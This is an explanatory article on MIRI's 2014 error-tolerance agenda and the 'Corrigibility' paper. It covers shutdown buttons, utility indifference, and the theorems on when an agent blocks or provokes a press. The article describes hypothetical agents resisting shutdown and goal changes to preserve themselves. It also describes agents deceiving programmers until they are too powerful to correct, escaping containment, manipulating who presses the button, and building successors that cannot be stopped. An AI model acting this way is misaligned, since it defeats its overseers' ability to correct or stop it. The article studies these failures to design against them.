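# Error-tolerant agent design in MIRI's 2014 research agenda

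## What was error-tolerant agent design in MIRI's 2014 agenda?

Error-tolerant agent design was one of three research areas in a technical agenda that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) released on 23 December 2014. It aimed at artificial intelligence (AI) systems that accept correction from the people who built them, even if those people made mistakes in the process. An agent here is a system that chooses actions to reach goals. The agenda dealt with agents more intelligent than any human, which were hypothetical in 2014, and MIRI assumed that the first version of such an agent would contain errors.

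MIRI is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. By its own account, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years, Yudkowsky had come to think that matching such a system's values to human ones would be a problem in its own right, and most of the institute's research turned to it. The institute took its present name in 2013 and until 2018 concentrated on the mathematics underlying the problem. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, who both worked at MIRI, wrote the agenda early in that period. Soares became executive director in 2015, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

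Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, built their programme on three questions: how to create an agent that reliably pursues the goals people give it, how to specify good goals formally, and how to ensure that the agent will help its programmers improve its design, "given that mistakes in the initial version are inevitable".

The agenda had a research area for each question. Highly reliable agent design covered the theory of how an agent should reason and decide, including how it should reason about a world that contains the agent itself and about successors smarter than it is. Value specification, which the first version of the agenda headed "The Value Learning Problem", covered the choice of goals. The standard example of the problem is an agent that tries to cure cancer by stealing resources and kidnapping test subjects, because its makers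 failed to write down everything they meant by "cure cancer". Error-tolerant agent design addressed the third question. It is a safeguard against failures in the other two areas, since an agent with flawed reasoning or goals does much less harm if its makers can still repair it.

The agenda spends about six pages on highly reliable agent design and about one on error tolerance, so several arguments about error tolerance get only a sentence or two. *Corrigibility* (2015), by Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, sets them out more fully. The connection is easy to miss because the agenda cites "Soares and Fallenstein (2015)" for this topic, and the only matching entry in its reference list is a report on reasoning under logical uncertainty. But MIRI's release announcement, *Our new technical research agenda overview*, lists "Corrigibility"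 first among six supporting papers.

### Why an agent would resist correction

Engineers who find a fault in an ordinary AI system shut it down and edit its code. Soares and Fallenstein opened their section on error tolerance by doubting that this would keep working for a system on its way to superintelligence (intelligence well beyond the best human minds in practically every field). Such a system could acquire new hardware, alter its own software or create other agents to act for it, leaving the original programmers with only doubtful control. This is especially likely if the system has a reason to resist them, which Soares and Fallenstein thought it would have by default.

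They took the argument largely from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. It concerns agents that maximize expected utility. A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for better. Since the agent cannot be sure which outcome an action will bring, it weights the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here *a* is an action, the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, and the agent picks the action with the highest total. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of his 2008 lecture, Omohundro (2009) used a theorem from economics to argue that an advanced AI would work like this. According to the theorem, an agent is open to exploitation unless it behaves as if it maximized some utility function. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles,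 using up time and energy without ending up better off. An AI that can inspect and rewrite itself has a reason to remove such flaws.

Suppose the utility function counts games of chess. A chess robot that is switched off plays no more games, so its function gives a very low score to any action that allows a shutdown, and the robot will act to prevent one. On his site, Self-Aware Systems (2013), Omohundro used the same robot to discuss a milder intervention, changing its utility function so that it plays checkers as well. To illustrate with made-up numbers, say the robot expects to play 1,000 games of chess if it is left alone and 500 after the change. It judges the change by its current function, which gives checkers no value, so it expects a loss of 500 games. It therefore resists, even though the change is small and the modified robot would accept its new goal.

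*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues more generally that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, which gives it a reason now to prevent changes to them. This reason doesn't depend on hatred of humans or a survival instinct. Bostrom called preserving final goals "goal-content integrity" and thought it in a sense more basic than self-preservation, because software can copy itself or switch bodies, so it need not protect the particular machine it runs on. The argument covers only final goals, and an agent will still revise its subgoals when it learns something new.

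An agent can have an incentive to resist correction even after it learns what its programmers meant. Soares and colleagues imagined an agent that maximizes a utility function U and then learns that its programmers intended a different function, U\*. This changes the agent's beliefs but not its goal. Switching to U\* still rates poorly according to U, so the agent has a reason to stop the programmers from making the switch, and deceiving them may be the easiest way. In bad cases, the agent might behave exactly as a U\*-maximizer would until it was too powerful for anyone to correct. The agenda gives a human parallel. People know that natural selection "intended" sexual pleasure to serve reproduction, but that knowledge doesn't make them give up contraceptives.

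The argument concerns idealized agents, and in 2014 nobody could test it on a system of the kind it describes. Both of its originators also listed exceptions. Omohundro allowed that an agent might discard part of its utility function to save storage, or add a desire to retaliate in order to deter enemies. Bostrom included agents with final goals about their own goals, such as a goal to become motivated by compassion. His exception shows that a goal-directed agent could, in principle, welcome certain changes to itself. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) defined his drives as tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In their work on error-tolerant agent design, Soares and Fallenstein accepted this default and asked how to design against it.

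### Containment and the evolved radio

One answer is to let the agent resist but restrict what it can do so that it cannot succeed. Soares and Fallenstein expected this to be quite difficult, citing a story from evolutionary hardware research as evidence.

In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that puts out a steady rhythmic signal. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of such cases, retells it. The search algorithm worked on a real board of switches and transistors. The experimenters had deliberately left out capacitors, the parts that normally set a circuit's timing. The algorithm scored each candidate on whether it produced a signal, how close the signal came to 25,000 cycles per second and how steady it was. One circuit earned a nearly perfect score, but its output fluctuated wildly on an oscilloscope. The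 search had produced a radio receiver instead of an oscillator. The circuit used the printed tracks of the board as an antenna and amplified signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. The experimenters sampled the output for two milliseconds, and the signals were stable enough over that time to pass.

Soares and Fallenstein pointed out that the algorithm could never have found this solution on a simulated board that included only the features that seemed relevant. The designers of a container for a superintelligent agent have to list the ways out of it, and they work from a simplified picture of the world. An agent with an incentive to escape would search the real world, so it could find a way out that they hadn't listed.

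The case supports part of that. It shows that a blind and fairly weak search can find a physical resource its designers had not thought about. But nothing in the case was trying to escape, and the scoring rule was also at fault because it rewarded amplified noise. The conclusion about superintelligent escape is drawn by analogy (if a search this simple can do it, a far more capable one surely can). The agenda says that such systems would be hard to contain "if they have incentives to escape". Later on the same page, it says research on reliable containment could prove fruitful, but it does not rely on containment alone.

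### Corrigible reasoning

MIRI preferred to design agents that had no incentive to escape, manipulate or deceive. These agents would reason as if they were "incomplete and potentially flawed in dangerous ways" and would therefore stay open to correction while running. MIRI called such reasoning corrigible.

An ordinary utility maximizer can be unsure about almost anything in the world, but it cannot doubt the standard by which it ranks outcomes. If its programmers rush to switch it off, it treats them as an obstacle to a high score. An agent that regarded itself as incomplete, in the sense Soares and Fallenstein had in mind, would treat the same rush as a sign that something may be wrong with it, possibly something it cannot detect from the inside, and would let the programmers go ahead. This behavior is easy to picture, but Soares and colleagues admitted that they were "not even close" to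 being able to formalize it.

In place of a formal account they defined the behaviour they wanted. An AI system is corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, despite the default incentives for rational agents to resist shutdown or changes to their preferences. The words "what its creators regard as" are important, because they give the agent no right to decide first whether the correction is a good one. The paper then lists the least that this involves:

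- The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons if they break, or at least tells the programmers about the breakage.
- It preserves their ability to correct it as it modifies itself or builds new systems, so that any agent it creates is corrigible too.

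To meet the list's requirements, an agent must do more than shut down on request. It must also report a broken shutdown button and avoid building a successor that won't shut down on request.

Soares and Fallenstein also put this problem on the agenda because they expected early smarter-than-human systems to do much of the later research, and they wanted humans to work on whatever could not be handed over safely. An AI has its own reasons to improve its vision software, but if it is not already corrigible, it has no such reason to work honestly on corrigibility. People would be asking a system with an incentive to deceive them how to build one without that incentive.

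### Two remedies they rejected

Within a paragraph, the agenda dismisses two fairly obvious ways of making an agent corrigible. The companion paper gives the reasons.

One approach is to make the agent uncertain about its own goals. Its makers give it a range of candidate utility functions, rather than a fixed one, and a method for learning from people which candidate is right. Such an agent has a motive to listen, and Soares and colleagues granted that its preferences might appear to change as it learned. They objected that although the method may correct a programmer's mistake about a particular value, the agent will defend the method itself even if the programmers got it wrong, for the same reason that the chess robot defends its goal of playing chess.

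They illustrated this with an example they called overly simple. Suppose the programmers tell the agent to maximize the internal satisfaction of all humans, whatever that turns out to consist in. The programmers feel safe because they can express dissatisfaction if the agent does something alarming, and it will take note. The agent is uncertain and eager to learn, and it has reason to find out whether opiates or stimulants give people more satisfaction. Once it has started drugging people, it can be expected to resist anyone who tries to turn it off. Their protest is only evidence of how satisfied they are at that moment, and the agent already knows a way to make them more satisfied. The programmers wanted to withdraw the instruction about satisfaction, but the design gives them no way to do so.

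The example shows that uncertainty can help only with mistakes that the learning method can represent, and the programmers have no guarantee that it can represent theirs.

The other remedy is to keep the utility function and add penalties for deceiving the programmers, blocking the shutdown button, or building agents without buttons. But to penalize deception, the programmers have to define it in code, and the definition will cover some cases and miss others. The agent that maximizes U and believes its programmers wanted U\* still gains if they come to think that U and U\* are the same. Suppose (the numbers are again only illustrative) that the programmers' false belief is worth 100 points to the agent and that the penalty for deception, as defined, is 1,000. The agent will avoid everything that meets the definition, but it will still have 100 points' worth of reason to look for some exotic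 way of influencing the programmers' beliefs that the definition misses. Raising the penalty to a million doesn't help, because the penalty doesn't apply to methods outside the definition.

Soares and colleagues argued that programmers who make a computer search for ways to harm them have already done something wrong, however confident they are that the search will fail. They compared the penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil, which nobody would do.

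This is a judgment about good engineering, not a proof that penalties cannot work. Real appliances have cut-outs in case the main design fails, and the argument allows for penalties as a similar backup. It opposes relying on penalties alone, because safety would then depend on human definitions holding up against an agent that is better than humans at finding gaps in them. The paper describes the work as being at a very preliminary stage and concludes only that neither approach seems likely to lead to a general understanding of corrigibility.

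### The three technical problems

The agenda's section on error tolerance uses arguments to set out three problems for other people to work on: corrigibility, utility indifference and domesticity. It contains no theorems or experiments.

**Corrigibility** is the broadest of these problems. Soares and Fallenstein asked how an agent would have to reason to account for being incomplete and possibly flawed in dangerous ways. Since they had no formal version of this question, they recommended starting with toy problems, hoping the insight would carry over. They described one, the shutdown problem, in which the task is to design preferences that lead an agent to shut down when someone presses a button, without giving it any incentive to cause or prevent the press. An agent with too strong a preference for being shut down may misbehave on purpose so that someone presses the button.

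**Utility indifference** is a narrower goal. It requires a utility function whose maximizer switches its preferences on demand and has no incentive to cause or prevent the switch. Armstrong's technique of the same name adds correcting terms so that the agent expects the same utility either way. His paper was still forthcoming when the agenda came out. Soares and Fallenstein called the technique a partial but not fully satisfactory solution, and their section on error tolerance comes no closer to reporting progress.

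**Domesticity** is another approach, in which an agent has an incentive to have only a low impact on the world, so that errors in its goals would matter less. Bostrom had used the word in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In a passage quoted in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014), he reasoned that it may be extremely difficult to say how a superintelligence should behave in general, but still feasible to say how it should behave in one particular situation. One could then motivate it to act only on a small scale and within a narrow context. His main example was an "oracle", a system that only answers questions. The post points out that even an oracle might acquire vast resources to make sure its answers were correct, and that its idea of a small impact would have to match ours.

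Soares and Fallenstein asked how an agent could safely be given such an incentive, and described three problems. An agent forbidden to affect the physical world at all could not think, because its memory chips are physical and change state with every step of its reasoning. An instruction to use only its own hardware could still allow it to use its motherboard as a radio. Bird and Layzell's circuit used only the parts on the board and the signals already in the room, so a rule against outside equipment would have permitted it. A rule against causing big changes is also hard to specify, because whatever the agent does influences its programmers, who go on to influence the world in chaotic ways. An answer on a screen may lead someone to publish a paper or cancel a flight, with consequences that nobody can trace. The agent cannot safely answer anything if all of those consequences count as its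 impact, so its designers would need a rule for deciding which ones do.

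## What did the "Corrigibility" paper prove about the shutdown problem?

"Corrigibility" contains six short theorems about a simplified agent with a shutdown button. The first two show how a fixed payoff for shutting down can give the agent a reason to interfere with the button. The other four concern utility indifference, which removes that reason but creates two new problems. Soares and colleagues neither solved the shutdown problem nor proved it unsolvable.

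### The model

In the model, the agent takes a first action, a1. The programmers then either press the button or leave it alone, and the agent makes an observation, o, which includes whether they pressed it. Finally, the agent takes a second action, a2. The agent knows how likely each observation is after each first action, so it can work out which first actions make a press more or less likely.

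There are two utility functions. UN covers normal work. It is the programmers' first attempt to write down their goals, and it may be wrong, which is why they want a button. US rewards shutting down. Soares and colleagues assumed that the programmers already had a suitable US, and admitted that this was unrealistic. The task is to combine the two into a single function U that meets five requirements, which they called desiderata:

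1. U gives the agent a reason to shut down after a press.
2. U gives it no reason to prevent a press.
3. U gives it no reason to press the button itself or to get someone else to do so.
4. U gives it a reason to build subagents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. In all other respects, the agent maximizes UN.

### A fixed payoff for shutting down

The obvious way to combine the functions is to let U equal UN if nobody presses the button and US if somebody does. Suppose US assigns a fixed utility, c, to shutting down and less to anything else. The size of c would make no difference to an agent that had only US, because shutting down would still rank highest. It matters in the combined function because the agent can compare the utility it expects if somebody presses the button with the utility it expects if nobody does.

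Take an agent with three possible first actions (the numbers are illustrative). The default action is worth 10 according to UN if no press follows, and it leaves a 0.5 chance of a press. Blocking the button takes some effort, so it is worth only 9, but it cuts the chance of a press to 0.1. Provoking the programmers is also worth 9 and raises the chance to 0.9. The expected utilities are:

- default: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × c = 5 + 0.5c
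- blocking: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × c = 8.1 + 0.1c
- provoking: 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × c = 0.9 + 0.9c

Blocking beats the default if c is below 7.75, and provoking beats it if c is above 10.25. The table gives the totals for three payoffs.

| Payoff for shutdown | Default | Blocking | Provoking | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 | 8.6 | 5.4 | blocking |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 | default |
| 12 | 11 | 9.3 | 11.7 | provoking |

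Theorem 1 generalizes the first result. If an action slightly lowers the agent's UN and makes a press less likely, there is a payoff low enough for the agent to prefer that action. Theorem 2 proves the reverse case, for actions that make a press more likely. Soares and colleagues noted that the definition only roughly captures manipulation. An agent that takes extra care to make a subagent correctable might also reassure its programmers, and so lower the chance of a press without manipulating them.

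In this example, the agent has no incentive to block or provoke a press if the payoff is between 7.75 and 10.25. The paper proposes setting c to the most the agent could get from UN without a press, which here is 10. The payoff has to be set more precisely when the agent loses less by interfering. If blocking and provoking were each worth 9.9 instead of 9, the safe range would shrink to between 9.775 and 10.025.

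No fixed shutdown payoff will stay in the safe range for long, though. The programmers may not know in advance how much UN the agent can expect, and the amount changes as it works. If the agent wins a lottery, normal operation looks better than shutdown, and the agent has a reason to prevent the button from being pressed. After a bad loss, it has a reason to get the button pressed. The payoff therefore has to change with the UN the agent expects, and utility indifference is a way to do this.

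### Utility indifference

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person sitting in a room with a finger on a detonator button, ready to blow up an AI at the first hint that it was turning against humanity. A capable AI would take control of the detonator or the person first. One could try to prevent this by making the AI believe that nobody would ever press the button. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, changed the AI's values instead, because "the button would never be pushed" is hard to define in basic terms and nobody can predict what a false belief will do to a superintelligence.

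His design puts a chance event, such as a quantum measurement, between the button and the explosives. The measurement nearly always gives 1, which sets off the explosives, and very rarely gives 0, which blocks the signal. Armstrong then corrected the utility of every world in which the result was 1:

v = u − U(E1) + U(E0)

Here u is the original utility of the world and v the corrected one. E1 and E0 are the sets of worlds that share a history up to the measurement, which gives 1 in E1 and 0 in E0. U is the average utility of a set. The correction subtracts the utility the AI could expect from an explosion and adds the utility it could expect if the signal failed. The two results are then worth the same to the AI on average, so it gains nothing by disarming the explosives. The programmers can apply the correction without understanding u in any depth.

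The shared history is essential. Armstrong's first version averaged over all the worlds with each result, and he credited Bostrom with finding the flaw in his post *AI indifference through utility manipulation* on the discussion forum LessWrong. Suppose there are four equally likely worlds. The two in which the signal fails are worth 2 and 0, and the two with an explosion are both worth 0. The averages are 1 and 0, so the correction adds 1 to each explosion world and the AI is indifferent. Then it learns something that rules out one world of each kind, leaving a failure world worth 2 and an explosion world worth 1 after the correction. It now prefers that the signal fail. Comparing only worlds with the same history prevents this, because nothing the AI can observe before the measurement will distinguish them.

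Soares and colleagues adapted the idea to their three-step model. Their U equals UN if nobody presses the button. If somebody does, it equals US plus a correction that depends on the first action:

f(a1) = E[UN | no press; a1] − E[US | press; a1]

E is the expected value. The first term adds the utility the agent would have expected without a press, so the agent has no reason to prevent one. The second term subtracts the utility it expects from US, which removes any reason to cause a press.

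Theorem 3 states that the agent obeys the button. By the time of its second action, f(a1) is a fixed amount that it can no longer affect, so it does whatever US ranks highest, which is to shut down. Theorem 4 concerns the first action. In the case of a press, the agent expects

E[US | press; a1] + f(a1) = E[UN | no press; a1]

because the two US terms cancel. This is also what it expects without a press. Since the two cases are worth the same, the probability of a press drops out, and the agent ranks its first actions by E[UN | no press; a1] alone. In the earlier example the default scores 10 and the other two actions score 9, whatever US pays. The agent will not give up any UN, however little, to change the chance of a press.

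According to Theorem 5, the agent therefore chooses its first action exactly as a UN-maximizer would if it were certain that nobody would press the button. The agent doesn't hold this belief and can predict a press as well as anyone can, but the prediction doesn't affect what it does. This satisfies the first requirement and, on one reading, the fifth. It also causes both failures discussed in the rest of the paper.

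### Machines that nobody can stop

For example, the agent might have to write the software for the heavy machinery on a construction project it is starting. It could design the software to halt the machines safely when someone presses the shutdown button, or it could skip that work.

Suppose UN assigns 10 to leaving out the stop function and 9.99 to including it. Suppose also that US assigns −1,000 to a shutdown if the machines keep running and 0 if they halt. If the agent leaves the function out, f equals 10 − (−1,000), or 1,010, so the agent expects −1,000 + 1,010 = 10 when the button is pressed. With the function it expects 9.99, so it leaves the function out. By Theorem 6, this happens however small the saving in UN and however large the loss in US.

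The minus sign in front of US causes this, because the agent receives a larger correction when it lowers its expected utility under US. The Arbital wiki article *Utility indifference* credits the argument to Yudkowsky and Fallenstein and draws a rule from it: "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function". The same reasoning applies when the agent rewrites its own code. It will not accept even the slightest inconvenience to keep its shutdown function, so the fourth requirement fails completely.

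Soares and colleagues wrote that Armstrong's own version avoids this failure. Armstrong nevertheless named it as the main issue that they had raised about indifference, and thought a small tweak might resolve it. By then he had extended the technique from shutdown to any change of goal, from a utility function u to another function v. After the change, the agent maximizes v with two correcting terms:

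v − E(v | the change goes through) + E(u | the change fails)

Armstrong proved that an indifferent agent pursues u until the change and v after it, and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change. He also acknowledged that, before the change, the agent will sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny amount of extra u. He considered this inherent to indifference, though possibly still undesirable.

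A true UN-maximizer would skip the stop function, so the fifth requirement is in tension with the fourth. Soares and colleagues could not settle how much time and effort an agent should spend on staying stoppable. It should not put this above everything else, because it might then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. Holtman (2019) later took up the problem in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, using a safety layer for utility maximizers.

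### Managing the news

For an example of the other failure, suppose the agent will see the result of a coin toss along with the state of its button, and that UN assigns 10 to heads and 0 to tails. The agent can either watch the coin or build a small arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails.

The agent ranks first actions by E[UN | no press; a1]. If it watches, this expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so heads is certain given no press, and the expected utility is 1 × 10 = 10. The agent therefore builds the arm.

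The arm has no effect on the coin, and the agent can predict that it will see tails and shut down half the time. But in those cases the correction gives it the utility it would have expected without a button press, and the arm has raised that utility to 10.

The preferred result can be as unlikely as you like. Such an agent would take wild gambles and arrange to be shut down in all but the best outcomes. If it cannot reach the button, it may commit to doing something destructive whenever the outcome is worse than expected, so that people will press the button for it. Conversely, if the programmers would shut the agent down on seeing something that UN wrongly rates as very good news, the agent has a reason to change them so that they no longer react that way. The second and third requirements therefore fail as well, even though Theorem 4 had ruled out the simpler kind of interference.

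Arbital gives a larger example for a related design, in which the agent treats the chance of a press as fixed at 25%. An asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting Earth. The agent takes control of the button and commits to pressing it if and only if the asteroid hits. It then behaves as if it had cut the chance of a strike to 25%.

Armstrong's 2010 design resists this trick. In the comments under *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, a reader proposed an almost identical scheme in which the AI buys a lottery ticket and arranges to die if it loses. Armstrong replied that the lottery would be over before the measurement took place. The ticket has lost whether or not the explosives go off, so the AI's compensation is the value of surviving with a losing ticket. The paper's version lacks this protection because it compares all the cases where the button is pressed with all the cases where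 it isn't, and the agent can influence which group a case falls into.

But Armstrong's AI still acts as if the signal were certain to fail. He explained in the same exchange that it counts the rewards it would get if the signal failed and ignores those it would get if the signal got through. It would therefore accept a bet that gained it 1 if the signal failed and lost it 1,000 if the signal got through, even though the signal almost always gets through. Fallenstein (2015), in *Forum digest: corrigibility, utility indifference and related control ideas*, wrote that Armstrong's approach avoids the exact problem in the "Corrigibility" paper but still makes the agent do stupid things.

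### A repair and a blackmailer

Soares and colleagues suspected that counterfactual reasoning could fix the news problem. Their agent calculates what to expect given that nobody pressed the button, so it treats an unpressed button as evidence that the coin landed heads. With counterfactual reasoning, it would instead consider what would have happened if the button had stayed unpressed and everything else, including the coin, had been the same. They left the details to future work, and readers worked out a version when Soares announced the paper on LessWrong.

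One reader, Karl, suggested calculating the compensation from what the agent observes. If the coin lands tails and the arm presses the button, the agent receives what UN would have given it after tails, which is nothing. The arm is then worth 5, the same as watching.

Another reader extended this to the problem of successors by counting both utility functions in both cases:

- without a press, U = UN(a1, o, a2) + the best US available after a1 and o
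- with a press, U = US(a1, o, a2) + the best UN available after a1 and o

Once the agent has seen the button, only the first term depends on what it does next, so it works normally or shuts down as required. When it chooses its first action, both utility functions count. Machinery without a stop function now scores 10 − 1,000 = −990, while machinery with one scores 9.99 + 0 = 9.99, so the agent includes the stop function. A press changes neither total, so the agent has no reason to seek or avoid one.

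Soares replied that MIRI had found something similar a little earlier and that the method seemed to satisfy all five requirements. He wasn't very confident in it, because he and his colleagues had taken some time to notice the news problem in their first version. He restated the repair in terms of causal intervention. To work out what would have happened otherwise, the agent imagines that something from outside has set the button to its other state and follows the consequences.

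A further comment in the discussion showed how to exploit this. Suppose the programmers are going to press the button, and someone offers the agent a deal in which it gives up 1 unit of UN now and receives 2 if the button is not pressed. Accepting will lose the agent 1 unit. But if the button is pressed, the agent's utility includes the UN it would have had without the press, and in that imagined case it gains −1 + 2 = 1 from the deal. It gains 0 by refusing, so it accepts a deal that it knows will lose it 1 unit. Armstrong's AI has the same weakness, since it too cares about what people promise it in a case that almost never happens.

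Soares tried treating the state of the button as a separate variable from everything else the agent observes, including whether people appear to be pressing it. This protects the agent from offers that depend on what people do. But a blackmailer can make the offer depend on the variable itself, and Soares conceded that the agent would still pay. The natural fix is to make the agent act as if nobody could respond to that variable, which he thought sounded "really difficult to set up and horribly hacky".

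The repair also depends on how heavily US counts against UN. A reader pointed out that the most dangerous decisions tend to be those with the most UN at stake, where concern about shutdown is most easily outweighed. For example, an agent might decide that it had to take over the world to save it, and that making its army of subagents stoppable was not worth the risk of failure. The reader thought a well-designed US could deal with this by penalizing larger failures more. Soares agreed with the concern and said US was really hard to specify.

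### How much the theorems settle

Theorems 3 to 6 apply to one formula for combining UN and US, which leaves open whether a more complicated formula could avoid the problem. Fallenstein reported that this question was not quite well-formed. The answer depends on what it means to maximize UN before the button is pressed. If it means maximizing E[UN | no press; a1], as in Theorem 5, this determines the agent's first action, and every formula that meets the condition leads to the same arm and the same unstoppable machinery. If it means something else, someone has to specify what, and they cannot use a theorem to determine which meaning the programmers should want.

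Even a perfect formula would need a definition of shutting down. A program on a single computer can save its state and turn off the power. An agent constructing a building is harder to stop safely, because suddenly cutting off its control of the machinery could endanger people nearby. If shutting down included taking down what it had built, parts of the agent could keep running for days.

Soares and colleagues concluded that the problem was "wide open" and that a solution might require giving up utility maximization, though they did not know what could replace it. They used the shutdown button as a toy model for studying how to remove an agent's incentives to deceive and manipulate its programmers, and had no plans to attach one to a real machine. They thought it quite likely that the eventual theory of corrigible reasoning would look nothing like this model.

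## Did the label become "corrigibility", and why did it fall out of use?

"Error tolerance" was not renamed "corrigibility". The word "corrigibility" and the paper on it both came before the agenda, which listed corrigibility as one of three problems under the wider heading of error tolerance. MIRI then used both terms for at least three years, during which "corrigibility" came to cover much of what "error tolerance" had meant. After that, MIRI largely stopped using "error tolerance" to describe its work.

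### The order of events

In May 2014, people in a Facebook thread were looking for a name for an idea MIRI had already been discussing. Robert Miles, now known for his videos on AI safety, suggested "Corrigible Reasoning", using "corrigible" in its dictionary sense of "capable of being corrected". An AI that lacked this property would be "incorrigible". Years later, Yudkowsky remembered coining the term himself, possibly at a MIRI workshop, and objected when someone credited Miles. After a reader produced the thread, Yudkowsky agreed that Miles had invented the word, but distinguished inventing a concept from looking for a name for it.

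MIRI released the paper on 18 October 2014. Its announcement, *New paper*, described corrigibility as "a new problem area in Friendly AI research". Friendly AI was MIRI's older term for advanced AI that is good for humanity. Within weeks Soares had posted the *MIRI research guide*, a reading list for would-be researchers, on LessWrong, with a section headed "Corrigibility". He called the field "basically brand-new" and told readers that a paper or two would bring them up to date. In the comments he gave about a 15% chance that the standard theory of utility maximization would prove inadequate, partly because he still had no formal account of corrigibility.

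The guide's section covered the shutdown problem and utility indifference. It also listed four posts by Armstrong on "reduced impact" AI, the subject the agenda would soon call domesticity. All three of the agenda's error-tolerance problems therefore appeared under the heading "Corrigibility" before the agenda came out.

The agenda followed on 23 December. Soares and Fallenstein kept Miles's phrase "corrigible reasoning" but put it in a section called "Error-Tolerant Agent Designs", the earliest known use of the wider label.

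Citation dates can make this order look reversed. The paper by Soares and colleagues appeared at a workshop at the January 2015 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, so bibliographies usually date it 2015 and the agenda 2014. Someone who reads only the dates will conclude that the wider label came first and the narrower word replaced it.

### The delegation argument in two versions

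The main change of wording in MIRI's revised agenda is away from "corrigibility", though the agenda would be a natural place to find that name if MIRI had adopted it for the area. The change occurs in the argument that people must themselves do any research they cannot safely leave to machines.

The argument begins with the idea that a sufficiently intelligent machine could improve itself, which goes back to the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop on AI. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good added that self-improvement might create a feedback loop, an "intelligence explosion".

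In the first version, Soares and Fallenstein gave "corrigibility research" as their example of work that humans should keep doing themselves, and contrasted it with computer vision.

The revised version, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, names "error-tolerant agent design" instead. Soares and Fallenstein also broadened the claim, arguing that nobody can safely delegate *any* AI problem, including error tolerance, to a highly intelligent agent with incentives to manipulate or deceive its programmers.

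They kept computer vision as the contrast, although the new wording also rules out giving such an agent vision research. The contrast still works if it is about whether a system can repair its own defect. An automated engineer with poor vision can still do sound work on vision, and the results will help it see better. If the defect is a motive to deceive, people have reason to distrust everything the system produces, including its proposed repair.

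Soares and Fallenstein considered a way around this in the first version. People might build a system that makes "good enough" decisions, confine it to areas where they trust those decisions, and let it develop a better theory of decision-making by working out how humans would have wanted it to decide. But Soares and Fallenstein argued that existing knowledge was insufficient even for this approach, because people need to understand a task before they can safely hand it over. For example, a team that understands Bayesian reasoning, the standard method of revising probabilities in light of evidence, can ask a machine for better approximations to it. Without that theory, the team could only ask for "good ways to update probabilities" and would have trouble judging the results.

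The argument applies only to agents that have incentives to deceive and are capable enough to act on them, and it does not establish that every early system will be like that. It also does not cover work that people can check for themselves, such as a machine's proof, which a mathematician can verify without trusting the machine. But even a valid theorem about corrigibility is useful only if it defines corrigibility correctly, which a proof checker cannot determine.

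The section on error tolerance barely changed between the versions and still covers corrigibility, utility indifference and domesticity. The next section's heading changed from "The Value Learning Problem" to "Value Specification". In the introduction, the inevitable mistakes "in the initial version" became mistakes "in early AI systems".

MIRI explained in a July 2016 note that the new title was meant to help distinguish this agenda from a second one about machine learning. The note doesn't mention the changed example. The revised agenda appeared as a book chapter in 2017, with an abstract that shortened the label to "error tolerance" and described the aim as keeping inevitable flaws "manageable and correctable".

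### Error tolerance in the machine learning agenda

The second agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), described eight research topics and used two of the older labels to explain their purpose. It described value specification as making it easier to express intended goals as an objective function, the quantity that a system tries to maximize. It described error tolerance as designing systems that avoid large side effects and harmful incentives even if the objective function is somewhat wrong.

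Their opening example shows the difference. A team asks a system for a plan to find a cure for Parkinson's disease. The system might propose renting computers to search efficiently through possible remedies, or building so many robotic laboratories that they damage the biosphere. Work on value specification would help the team write an objective that excludes the laboratories, while work on error tolerance would limit the damage if the team left something out.

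Corrigibility comes two levels down in this scheme. Taylor and colleagues gave it as an example of error tolerance and described it as "a subproblem of averting instrumental incentives". An instrumental incentive is a reason to do something that helps with almost any goal. Corrigibility deals with one such incentive, the incentive to resist shutdown. Averting instrumental incentives also covers the incentive to acquire money or computing power, which a system might have even if nobody was trying to correct it.

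Low impact became a separate topic from corrigibility, called "impact measures". Another topic, "mild optimization", concerned systems that stop once they have achieved a goal well enough. Mild optimization could also limit the harm from a badly written goal, but it had not been among the agenda's three problems.

None of the eight topics has "error tolerance" in its name. Taylor and colleagues also acknowledged that the line between their two labels can be blurry, because people value protection from programmers' mistakes, and a complete specification of human values would therefore include error tolerance.

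MIRI later combined error tolerance and value learning, which had been separate areas in 2014, in one section of its research page, *Aligning advanced AI with human interests*. This version of the page lists a preprint from October 2017, so it dates from then or later. It tags the machine learning agenda "Error tolerance focus" and the older agenda "High reliability focus". In the section "Error Tolerance and Value Learning", MIRI asks how to make an advanced learning system accept and assist with the debugging of its goals, and lists two papers, "The Value Learning Problem" and "Corrigibility". This is the latest known use of "error tolerance" as a heading for MIRI's research.

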